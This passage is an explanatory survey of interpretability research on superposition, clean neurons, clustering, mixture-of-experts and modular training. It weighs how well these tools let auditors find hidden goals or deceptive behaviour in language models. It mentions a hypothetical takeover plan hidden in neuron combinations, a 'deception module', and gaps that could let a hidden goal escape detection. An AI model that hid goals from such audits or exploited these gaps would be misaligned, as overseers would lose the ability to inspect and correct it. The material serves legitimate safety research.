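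### Computing with overlapping features

So far the network has only stored and recovered features. Overlap between modules would be harder to work around if networks also computed with features in superposition, since each neuron would then serve several purposes.

Elhage and colleagues tested this with the absolute value, which a network can compute cleanly using two neurons per feature, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. They trained a network with too few neurons for that, and when the features were sparse, it developed neurons that each worked on several features at once. They suggested that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron.

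Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024) proposed other models, built from small logical operations. A scheme of this kind is easy to sketch. Suppose there are 1,000 yes/no features, and for each of the roughly 500,000 pairs the network has to be able to report whether both members are on. It has 10,000 neurons. Each neuron reads 50 features chosen at random and computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} x_i - 1\Big)$$

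where $S$ is its set of 50. The result is zero unless at least two of the 50 are on. Any given pair falls inside the sets of about 25 neurons, and the network checks the pair by averaging those 25. If both members are on and nothing else is, the average is 1. If only one member is on, along with some unrelated third feature, about 5% of the 25 neurons will happen to read the third feature too and respond wrongly, so the average comes to around 0.05. A threshold halfway between 0 and 1 will nearly always give the right answer, provided that few features are on at once.

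In this way, 10,000 neurons do the work of 500,000, and each helps check 1,225 pairs. If we sort the neurons into ten equal groups without regard to any particular pair, the 25 neurons that check a given pair will typically be spread over about nine of the groups. No group has a distinct function, so this form of distributed computation does rule out modules.

However, the module boundaries break down here because each neuron's features are chosen at random. If each neuron drew its 50 features from a single topic, the same method would work inside modules and leave their boundaries intact, but the network would lose the checks on pairs of features from different topics. The theory proves that wide sharing is possible and efficient, but whether training produces it is an empirical question.

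### The claim that neurons are already clean

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed much of the empirical case in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped build that case by co-writing *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper that presented a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. That neuron became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

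Cammarata looked at the same images again and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate it, and that round shapes inhibit it. A 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

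Cammarata similarly reinterprets the original circuit behind the idea of superposition. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and the researchers supposed that the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network uses that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

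InceptionV1's last layer had seemed almost entirely uninterpretable, which Cammarata attributes to the model's architecture and weak tools. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements that help deep layers learn, without changing its size or data, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader concepts, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car. The superposition hypothesis would instead predict neurons that combine unrelated concepts. This result is more informative than the V shape because it tests what happens when capacity is limited. However, it comes from an image model, and the features of language might be much sparser.

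Cammarata proposes recursive generalization as an alternative to superposition. During training, a neuron first learns one pattern and then builds related patterns from it. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron would see no connection between "iy" and "do it yourself". Another neuron, in a frontier language model, fired on "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. These inputs looked unrelated until Cammarata decoded the addresses, translated the text, and found "pr" in both.

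### How to read the percentages

The essay's best-known figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. A neuron can respond positively or negatively, and Cammarata counts each side, or "pole", separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. For OpenAI's older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a figure of about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The figure in 2023, when Cammarata was at OpenAI, was 1.7% of all the model's neurons.

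| Model | Year | Criterion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | A short explanation written by GPT-4 accounts for over half the variance in the neuron's activity | 1.7% of 307,200 neurons |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | The neuron has one main meaning | about 70% of 500 neurons |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | The pole has one main job | about 90% of poles |

The rise from 1.7% to 90% in the last column is not a reliable measure of progress. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who surveys the reactions in his newsletter thezvi, points out that the comparison isn't like for like. The models differ, and so do the units, since a neuron with one job on its positive side and an unrelated one on its negative side counts as two clean poles. The criterion differs even more. In 2023 an explanation had to predict how active the neuron would be, while the recent figures rest on a judgement that the neuron's inputs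 belong together. A neuron can meet the recent criterion without meeting the 2023 one. For example, "detects V shapes" explains why a neuron responds to both the cat and the car, but it may not predict very well how strongly the neuron responds to a given photograph.

Sampling error is a smaller concern. With 500 neurons, it is about four percentage points either way, so even on the same model, the gap between 1.7% and 70% must come from better tools, a looser criterion or both.

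Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers depend on which activations are counted. Counting weak activations brings in more related meanings. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds faintly to MAGA hats, and a neuron for the Titanic responds faintly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some neurons appeared to have a second role only because the tool looked just at the preceding text, and so missed that the Titanic neuron was often predicting the word "boat". In small samples that Cammarata examined closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted. A companion paper is to cover larger models, including Kimi K3, in more detail.

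Earlier in the year, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had treated polysemanticity as widespread in *NeuronScope*, and built a system of several AI agents to explain neurons that respond to multiple distinct concepts. Their position is closer to Cammarata's than it sounds. Cammarata would look for a history that connects the concepts Liu and colleagues see as distinct, and it isn't obvious what experiment would settle whether "diy" and "do it yourself" are one meaning or two.

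*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this question by measuring how few units account for a behaviour, which doesn't require interpreting any of them. The team found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. They then traced circuits directly on neurons using gradients, which measure how much a small change in each neuron would alter the output. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. In a task that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons carried the individual steps, and steering them changed the answer. Circuits this small shouldn't exist if computation were spread evenly across the model, but the study doesn't show that they form modules.

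### Harmless neurons in combination

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

Nanda also raises an objection that would hold even if every neuron represented a single concept. Researchers may be able to understand part of what a neuron does without ever being sure they understand all of it. A neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks, though neither label would alarm anybody. GPT-2 XL, which is small by present standards, has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and larger combinations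 could matter too.

A decent answer is that the combination can only have an effect if some later part of the network responds to it, and a complete map would label that part too. Cammarata uses the same reasoning to dismiss the car hidden among the dog neurons. But responding to the combination needn't be any single neuron's main function. In the pair-checking scheme, the answer for a pair exists only as an average over 25 neurons, each of which is used mostly for other pairs, so a survey of each neuron's main function would miss it. Such a signal could also be in the weak activations, which the most favourable estimates exclude, even though the follow-up to Friedman and colleagues' work showed that weak signals can matter. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is still an open question.

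Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage. This could be true even if each neuron responded to a single concept, because knowing what activates a neuron is only a small part of knowing what the network does with it.

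Cammarata, the most prominent optimist about legible neurons, still recommends more detail than coarse descriptions provide. In passages that thezvi quotes, the essay compares the work to a jigsaw because each explained neuron constrains the explanations of its neighbours, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding just the parts we care about most. On this view, "deception" is a useful first label, but the units that contribute to deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that matters for alignment and that nobody will know without looking. Cammarata expects a search for one deception part to go badly, and the plan is instead to have AI agents map everything and then ask about deception.

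### What clean neurons would do for modules

If nearly all neurons did have one job, auditors who wanted a coarse description could name a group of neurons by reading its members' labels. They could also sort the model's own neurons into groups, without first training a sparse autoencoder and worrying about what its reconstruction leaves out. Deleting a group would be safer too, because fewer of its neurons would have a second, unrelated use.

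Giving every neuron a single clear job would not by itself produce modules. If each neuron also took strong input from every neuron in the layer before, we could understand each one, but no group of them would be self-contained. Conversely, the network with two pentagons has two perfect modules, although none of its neurons has a single clear job.

A neuron can also have one job and still serve several modules. The V-shape neuron helps to recognise both animals and vehicles. It fits within one module if the description has a module for shapes, but belongs to two if the modules are "animals" and "vehicles". The neuron that went from "iy" to "do it yourself" connects spelling with home repair. Recursive generalization explains why such meanings share a neuron, but the relation between them may be unrelated to an auditor's categories.

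Clean neurons don't remove superposition from the residual stream either, and arithmetic suggests that they guarantee it. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, which all write into a stream of 1,600 dimensions. If 70% of them have a distinct meaning, a single layer can write as many as 4,480 meanings into the stream, and their directions can't all be at right angles. Would-be modules communicate through this stream, so any overlap lies on the path between them. The overlap may do little harm if later layers filter out the interference, as the ReLU does in the pentagon, but we can't tell from the neurons' labels whether they do.

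Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with two poles, so the remaining 2% is more than 60,000 poles. An auditor who wants to show that the model has no hidden goal can't leave these out, particularly if neurons are hard to explain because their behaviour is rare or complicated.

Cammarata has come to think of neurons less as nouns than as control flow. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Cammarata as writing that a neuron's job is often "to gate a region of the network". If so, researchers might find regions by looking at what each gate switches on and off. But many gates could control the same neurons, so these regions might not form separate modules.

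In *The Next Five Hurdles*, Chris Olah once ranked superposition as the most important obstacle in the field and listed, as a separate problem, how to turn understandable pieces of a very large model into an understanding of the whole. For modules, the missing information is about connections, specifically how strongly groups of neurons interact and whether any grouping keeps most of the interaction inside the groups.

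## How far ordinary trained networks divide into modules

To look for such a grouping, researchers turn the network into a graph, with neurons as points and lines showing how strongly each pair is connected. They calculate that strength either from the weights or from how closely the two neurons' activations rise and fall together. A clustering algorithm then sorts the neurons into groups, keeping strong connections within groups as far as possible. The algorithm will find groups in any graph, even one with random connection strengths, so the groups mean little until researchers have compared them with a suitable control and ablated them to see what the network loses.

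### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for clusters in image classifiers. They took the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection, divided every network into 12 groups, and scored the division by its normalised cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the connections leaving group $i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the strengths of all the connections of every neuron in the group. Each term is the share of a group's connection strength that leads out of it. Twelve isolated groups would score 0, and twelve equal groups drawn at random from a network with uniform weights would score about 11. Before training, networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons scored between 10.2 and 10.4, so about 86%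 of the connection strength led out of the groups.

Trained networks usually scored lower than untrained ones of the same design, so the design alone doesn't explain the clusters. But training also makes weights uneven, and a graph with a few heavy lines and many light ones is easier to divide, however the lines are arranged. Filan and colleagues therefore added a second control, in which they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, keeping the same weights but changing their positions. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, were typically more clusterable than their shuffled versions. So were all six large models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs.

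One exception was a mid-sized image network trained without pruning (the removal of weak weights), which was no more clusterable after training than before. Another was small convolutional networks, where pruning gave no advantage in clusterability over the shuffled versions.

One experiment suggests that clusters come from the structure of the task. Researchers trained networks on pictures of two digits side by side. In one version, the correct answer was the last digit of their sum, so a network could process each half separately and combine the results at the end. In the other, both halves showed the same digit. Networks trained on sums were more clusterable relative to shuffled versions of themselves, but their raw clusterability scores were not higher.

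A graph made from weights leaves out the data, so a large weight counts in full even if the neuron it comes from is almost never active. Clusters in such a graph can meet the part of the definition of a module that concerns strong and weak interaction, but that doesn't show whether a cluster has an identifiable job.

### Importance and coherence

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether clusters of neurons have specialized functions. The study clustered neurons by weights or by correlated activations, split each cluster by layer, and compared every piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Matching size and layer matters because removing more neurons usually does more damage, and some layers are more fragile than others.

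They measured whether each group of neurons was important, meaning that ablating it lowers the network's accuracy, and whether it was coherent, meaning that its neurons deal with the same thing. They tested coherence by checking whether ablation hurt some classes of image much more than others, and whether a single synthetic image could strongly excite the whole group.

More clusters than expected by chance were unusually important for their size and layer, but the average cluster was not always more important than a random group. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means no difference from random groups, network-wide clusters based on weights averaged 1.21 for importance in a network trained on ImageNet and 0.68 in a similar network trained on the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset. Clustering can therefore find some groups worth studying, but it also picks out many that aren't.

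The clusters were generally coherent by the synthetic-image measure, but not by class. In every network tested this way, and with every clustering method, ablating a cluster spread the damage more evenly across classes, on average, than ablating random neurons did. This is discouraging for an auditor because "deceptive answer" is more like a class label than a visual texture. However, the evidence comes from image classifiers that are tiny by present standards.

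### A test near the decision boundary

In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild a classifier from smaller parts, one for each class, rather than clustering a network and then examining what the clusters do. They also set conditions for success. Smaller parts are appealing partly because software for proving properties of networks works much better on small networks.

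Each part is a copy of the original network with some units switched off. The weights stay fixed, and training only determines which units to keep. To classify an input, the rebuilt model runs all the parts and picks the class whose part gives the highest score.

Lee and colleagues call their conditions a contract. The first is that the rebuilt model must agree with the original near the decision boundary, where a small change to the input would change the answer. Most reasonable copies agree on easy inputs, so overall accuracy can hide large differences. As a practical measure of closeness to the boundary, they use the margin

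$$m(x) = F_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} F_j(x)$$

where $F_j(x)$ is the original's score for class $j$ and $y$ is the class it picks. They take the 20% of inputs with the smallest margins and allow disagreement on at most 10% of them. The contract also limits how much any two parts share. If $S_i$ and $S_j$ are the sets of units in two parts, then

$$\frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|} \le 0.5$$

Finally, each part must leave out at least 30% of the original's units.

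The team applied this to BERT-small, an early language model, on two tasks: sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes (DBPedia-14) and news stories into four (AG News). For comparison, they built parts with existing pruning methods.

| Task | How the parts were made | Disagreement | Greatest overlap | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14 | Learned selection of units | 0.052 | 0.36 | met |
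| AG News | Learned selection of units | 0.21 | 0.40 | not met |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, removing single weights | 0.0097 | 0.994 | not met |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, removing whole units | 0.38 | 0.99 | not met |
| DBPedia-14 | Pruning by mutual information | 0.35 | 0.87 | not met |

Wanda, a standard pruning method, matched the original network's behaviour most closely when removing single weights, but it kept almost the same subnetwork for all 14 classes. Ranking methods by agreement with the original alone would have put Wanda first despite this failure. Two image models, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, failed on CIFAR-10, where changes that improved agreement or reduced overlap between subnetworks made the other measure worse.

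Even the successful case is weaker evidence for modules than it looks. Each part keeps about half of the units. Two halves chosen at random would share a quarter of all units and together cover three quarters, an overlap of 0.33. The greatest overlap between two parts was 0.36, so that pair had about 53% of their units in common. The average unit belongs to about seven of the 14 parts. Meeting the contract shows that the parts aren't copies of one another, but they are closer to 14 circuits that share many units than to 14 modules.

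One of the 14 parts was also much less accurate than the average suggests. The best part disagreed with the original on 1.7% of boundary cases and the median part on 6.8%, but the worst disagreed on 51%. The rebuilt model still passes because it compares all 14 scores, so the other parts can make up for a bad one. If an auditor extracted only the worst part to use as a monitor for its class, it would match the original on boundary cases about as often as a coin toss would.

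The paper's abstract states that language transformers largely keep their boundaries when decomposed and that vision models often don't. The claim about language transformers rests on two tasks with the same small model, which passed one and failed the other. Lee and colleagues note that the tasks differ in vocabulary and subject as well as number of classes, and that only a controlled study could identify the cause of the failure. It is also unclear how to apply the contract to a model that writes free text, which has no short list of classes to divide the work by.

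### Communities in large language models

*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) gave early evidence of modules in language models. It reported that neurons specialised in the same function tended to cluster in the same groups, and that disturbing a group's activations significantly affected the matching function. Results from later work on larger models are less clear-cut.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, studied blocks of weights in three models of the Llama-2 family. They pruned the models to find which blocks mattered for which datasets, identified the cognitive skills each dataset calls on, and linked blocks that served similar skills. The blocks formed communities, each with its own mix of skills. But when the researchers clustered the skills themselves, the clusters didn't match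 familiar functions such as memory or language.

They then trained only the community associated with a set of skills on data for those skills. If the skills were located in that community, this should work better than training an equal number of random blocks. It changed the weights more than training random blocks did, but didn't clearly improve accuracy over it, and training the whole model worked best. The test is indirect, because the best place to add a skill may not be where the model already has it.

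In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for modules in activations, using a method that neuroscientists use to separate overlapping signals in brain scans. They found groups of neurons that were active together. Masking certain groups, typically less than 2% of the neurons, badly damaged performance. To see whether groups recur, they extracted ten templates from one set of texts and searched for them in new texts, counting even a 20% overlap as a match. Their tables add up to 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in the larger Qwen2.5-3B and only 19 in ChatGLM3-6B, the largest of the three. The team suspects that bigger models divide the work more finely, so ten templates are too few. That may be right, but the counts would also fall if bigger models had less stable groups.

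The most thorough search so far is by Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and scored each neuron's influence on the predicted next token $\hat{y}$ as

$$a = \left| h \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y} \mid x)}{\partial h} \right|$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation. This estimates how much the prediction would change if the neuron fell silent. They kept the top five neurons in each layer for each prompt, linked neurons that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, and clustered the resulting graph.

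They tested the groups, which they call communities, on millions of new prompts. To pass, a community had to meet three conditions. Ablating it had to change the model's prediction substantially, and ablating nearly all the other neurons in the same layers had to leave the prediction mostly intact. Those layers also had to matter for the prompt, since otherwise any group would meet the second condition.

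One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing the six neurons changes the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". The six layers contain 86,016 neurons. Keeping only these six, plus four that are active on almost everything, largely preserved the prediction on typical prompts ending in "an".

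Communities like this accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, and of twelve or more layers on 3.3%. For the other 90% or so of prompts, the search found no community that passed. In a smaller comparison, the original communities covered 9.9% of prompts and communities with shuffled members covered 2.9%, so the groups are real. Shilov and colleagues warn that 10.3% isn't an upper limit, because the method looks only at the last token and can miss groups for several other reasons.

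The communities' functions also differ greatly from what auditors look for. A language model classified 42% of the communities as completing common phrases such as "each other", 20% as suppressing a particular word, and under 4% as retrieving facts or computing something. The prompts came mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, which are unlikely to elicit deception. The method also finds frequent behaviours most easily, so it could miss a hidden goal.

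### Experts as ready-made parts

Some language models come already divided. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer's neurons sit in separate blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

$$y = \sum_i g_i E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i$ is its routing weight, which is zero for experts that the router didn't pick. An expert with zero weight has no effect on that token, so the boundaries between experts are real. Developers draw them mainly to save computation, though, and don't usually assign the jobs.

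Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* for using experts as units of description. They had a language model read the 20 texts on which an expert contributed most and write a one-sentence label. A second model then used the label to distinguish texts on which that expert was active from texts on which other experts were active. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. The labels describe narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, more often than broad subjects such as biology.

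The researchers also wrote new sentences to fit the labels of 30 experts. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels capture something about the experts, but they come from the texts on which an expert is most active and may miss what it does when it is less active. Herbst and colleagues warn that a short label can hide interactions between experts and advise against relying on interpretability alone as a safety guarantee.

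Experts look less cleanly divided by domain when their individual neurons are examined. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons of six models by their contribution on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and took the top 6.25% for each domain. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24%. The overlap expected by chance is about 6%. Specialised neurons therefore exist, but they are spread over experts that also serve other domains.

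The experts that hold more than their share of a domain's neurons make up 13 to 23% of all experts and contain 66 to 83% of the neurons exclusive to that domain. Deleting the "medicine experts" would therefore leave between a sixth and a third of the exclusively medical neurons in place, and would also reduce the model's performance on other subjects. That may be acceptable for a rough edit, but not when a developer has to be sure that an ability is gone.

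### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

Safe behaviour could be separate from everything else if it occupied its own subspace (a set of directions in the weights or activations), even if it didn't have its own neurons. Developers could then protect that subspace during further training.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a subspace specific to safety in five small Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted the weights of each base model from those of the version trained to behave safely, and took the main directions of the difference as the candidate subspace. They then trained the safe version further, either on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the weight change that lay in that subspace. This made both kinds of training more effective than keeping the part that lay in a random subspace.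 Any training seems to have a large effect along the candidate directions.

The researchers also tried to filter out harmful behavior. They trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, which raised Qwen-2.5 3B's accuracy on school mathematics from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale. Removing the part of the change from training that lay in the candidate subspace lowered both accuracy and harmfulness.

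A different subspace might still have worked, so they compared the main directions of the changes directly. If $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ hold perpendicular unit vectors spanning two subspaces of dimensions $k_V$ and $k_W$, the overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_V^{T} Q_W\|_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. If safety had its own subspace, safety training and harmful training should overlap most, because they push the same behaviour in opposite directions. They never did. In activations, two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with harmless ones.

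These results are strong evidence against safety being a large separate block, but weaker evidence against a narrow safety signal. The overlap measure compares the directions along which activations vary most, so a probe could still separate harmful from harmless prompts along a single direction in which activations vary little.

How separate a safety change is from the rest of the model seems to depend partly on choices made in training. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) examined safety training with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The similarity between the directions of the safety change and the model's main directions was typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 when training changed all the weights. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the changes from different kinds of training with one another, so the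 two findings don't conflict.

### What ablation can miss

Most of these studies rely on ablation, which can make a part look more or less important than it is. Ablation can miss a part that matters because other parts compensate for its loss, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose part A adds 1 to the evidence for an answer, and a later part B brings the total up to 1 whenever it falls short. Ablating A alone changes nothing because B adds the missing 1, and ablating B alone changes nothing because B normally adds nothing. Only ablating both shows that the answer depends on them. Such compensation is possible because later parts receive the output of earlier ones through the shared residual stream.

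The "an" community shows how much this sort of backup can hide when neurons are removed one at a time. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of its six neurons and measured how far the model's prediction moved using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons kept and 4.56 with none. Keeping only the strongest neuron brought it down to 0.68, so that neuron can produce most of the group's effect by itself. Yet removing any single neuron from the full six, even the strongest, barely changed the prediction. Removing the strongest and one particular other neuron raised the divergence to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20.

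Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting. Their measurements don't show whether the remaining neurons were already contributing enough or became more active after the loss, which would be self-repair in the strict sense. Either way, an auditor who ablated the neurons one at a time would have wrongly concluded that none of the six mattered. Clustering helps because it gives the auditor candidate groups of neurons to ablate together. Some groups lack this backup. In a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron moved the figure from 0.05 to 7.37.

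Ablation can also mislead researchers about what a part does. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic computer chip whose design engineers understand completely, and the methods didn't recover that design. Suppose a chip runs a chess program and a text editor, and only the chess program needs a certain circuit for adding numbers. Destroying that circuit would stop the chess program but not the editor, so the circuit would look like a chess module. A "deception module" identified in the same way might be a general part that, say, tracks what another person believes, which a model also needs to do in order to explain something clearly.

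### What a measured cluster tells an auditor

A cluster that stands out in comparison with shuffled networks gives an auditor a list of neurons to examine together. If ablating the cluster does more damage than ablating random groups of the same size and layer, the auditor also knows that the model relies on it for something. To identify the cluster's function, the auditor needs to know which behaviours ablation changes, which it doesn't, and whether the proposed function predicts what happens when the cluster's state is swapped between runs, as causal abstraction requires.

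A suspicious cluster can therefore be a useful lead, but finding none is poor evidence that a model is safe. The search in Llama-3.1-8B found no qualifying community for about 90% of prompts, even though some mechanism in the model still produced predictions for them.

A map of clusters may also become outdated without looking different. Zhou and colleagues tracked neurons and experts during the training of three families of open models. During pre-training, when a model learns from large amounts of text, the ranking of experts by importance stayed comparatively stable while the ranking of neurons kept shifting, with median correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between successive checkpoints. During post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, the neuron ranking hardly changed, with correlations above 0.99. A model's behaviour can change a great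 deal at that stage, but an auditor who compared only which parts were important before and after might see almost no difference.

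## Networks trained to have separate modules

If ordinary training doesn't divide a network into clearly separate modules, developers can change the training. They can reward any separation and then examine what each part does, or they can pick a behaviour in advance and make a chosen part of the network learn it.

### A reward for separation

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, scored a layer by the share of its squared weight that lies inside clusters. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight between input neuron $i$ and output neuron $j$, and every neuron belongs to one cluster, then

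$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2 \;\mathbf{1}[i \text{ and } j \text{ are in the same cluster}]}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

Take a layer with four inputs and four outputs, split down the middle into two clusters:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eight weights inside the clusters contribute 8 and the eight weights across them contribute 0.08, so $C = 8/8.08 = 0.99$. Squaring the weights makes the clusters look more separate than they are, because the weights across them make up 9% of the total by absolute size. If the inputs in one cluster are ten times as active as those in the other, they affect the other cluster's outputs as much as that cluster's own inputs do.

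A layer without any structure scores about $1/k$ when divided into $k$ equal clusters. For an ordinary image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a clustering algorithm adapted from Filan and colleagues' earlier study reached only 0.6 with two clusters, where chance is 0.5. Golechha and colleagues therefore trained networks to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} - \lambda \sum_u C_u$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the usual prediction error, $u$ runs over the layers to be divided, and $\lambda$ sets how much separation is worth. They assigned neurons to equal clusters arbitrarily, since starting from clusters that the algorithm had found gave no lasting advantage.

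Separating the weights turned out to be easy. These are the scores for Pythia-70m, a small language model, before and after two rounds of further training:

| Clusters | Chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

A one-layer transformer learned to add numbers and take the remainder after division by 113 with its modules completely separate and no loss of accuracy. It seems to use the same algorithm as an ordinary network.

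Getting the clusters to do different jobs was harder. To test whether they did, the researchers ran each network with only one cluster switched on, then with only that cluster switched off. In a CIFAR-10 network with four clusters, one cluster was sufficient and necessary for recognising deer, and another for trucks. In an early version of the paper, the researchers took this as evidence that modules specialise, but in a later version they concluded that their modules specialised no more than the parts of ordinary models, and hardly at all in language models.

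The language-model data were always consistent with that second reading. The team divided the neuron blocks of GPT-2 small into four clusters, took the examples that the whole model got right, and counted how many clusters failed on each when running alone. All four failed on about 30% of examples in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the modular one. The early version took this as a sign that the modular model needs fewer clusters per example. However, on many examples, only one of the modular model's clusters failed. Any of the other three could handle those examples alone, which makes them closer to spare copies than to specialists.

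The finding that circuits became smaller still held after the revision. When the researchers pruned CIFAR-10 networks down to the connections needed for one class, the ordinary network's circuits had on average 61% more parameters than the modular network's. Smaller circuits make a known behaviour easier to trace, but they don't give an auditor a list of named parts.

### Modules for moving along an axis

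Modules with recognisable jobs did emerge in a simpler setting. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, worked with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards which actions to take. They gave every neuron a position on a plane and penalised weights for both their size and the distance they span:

$$L_{cc} = \lambda_{cc} \sum \log\big((d_{ij} - d_s)\,|w_{ij}| + 1\big)$$

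Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two neurons and $d_s$ is a constant that sets how much distance matters. The training procedure also periodically swapped the positions of neurons when this lowered the penalty. Neurons that work together therefore ended up close together, and most long connections disappeared.

The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and played three games in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. In the first, the agent has to reach the correct key out of two. In the second, it has to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles. The third is a three-dimensional version of the second.

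To find the modules, the researchers started with the Louvain algorithm, a standard way of finding communities in a graph. It divided these networks poorly, partly because the input neurons have so many connections. The researchers therefore left the inputs out at first, then merged neighbouring modules while doing so improved the sum of two scores. One score was isolation, the share of a module's connection strength that stays inside it. The other measured how well the modules matched groups of neurons whose activations rise and fall together.

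Each module controlled movement along one axis. Soligo and colleagues checked this by replacing all of a module's weights with −50, which effectively disables it. In the key game, disabling one module cut up and down moves by 95%. In a less heavily penalised network for the same game, disabling the corresponding module cut up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the left–right module cut left and right moves by only 42%. Reversing the signs of a module's weights did more harm than disabling it, because the agent then moved the wrong way. In the key game, up and down moves originally led to 37 successes for every failure. With the module disabled, they led to 9 successes for every failure, and with its signs reversed, they led to 103 failures for every success.

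This is a much better result for modules than the one from language models, but the task helps a great deal, since moving left and moving up are nearly separate problems. They overlap because both depend on which key is the right one, and the two modules kept sharing that input however strong the penalty was. Lying well requires knowledge of the facts, the listener and what the listener already believes, so it has more in common with the part of the task the modules shared than with movement along either axis.

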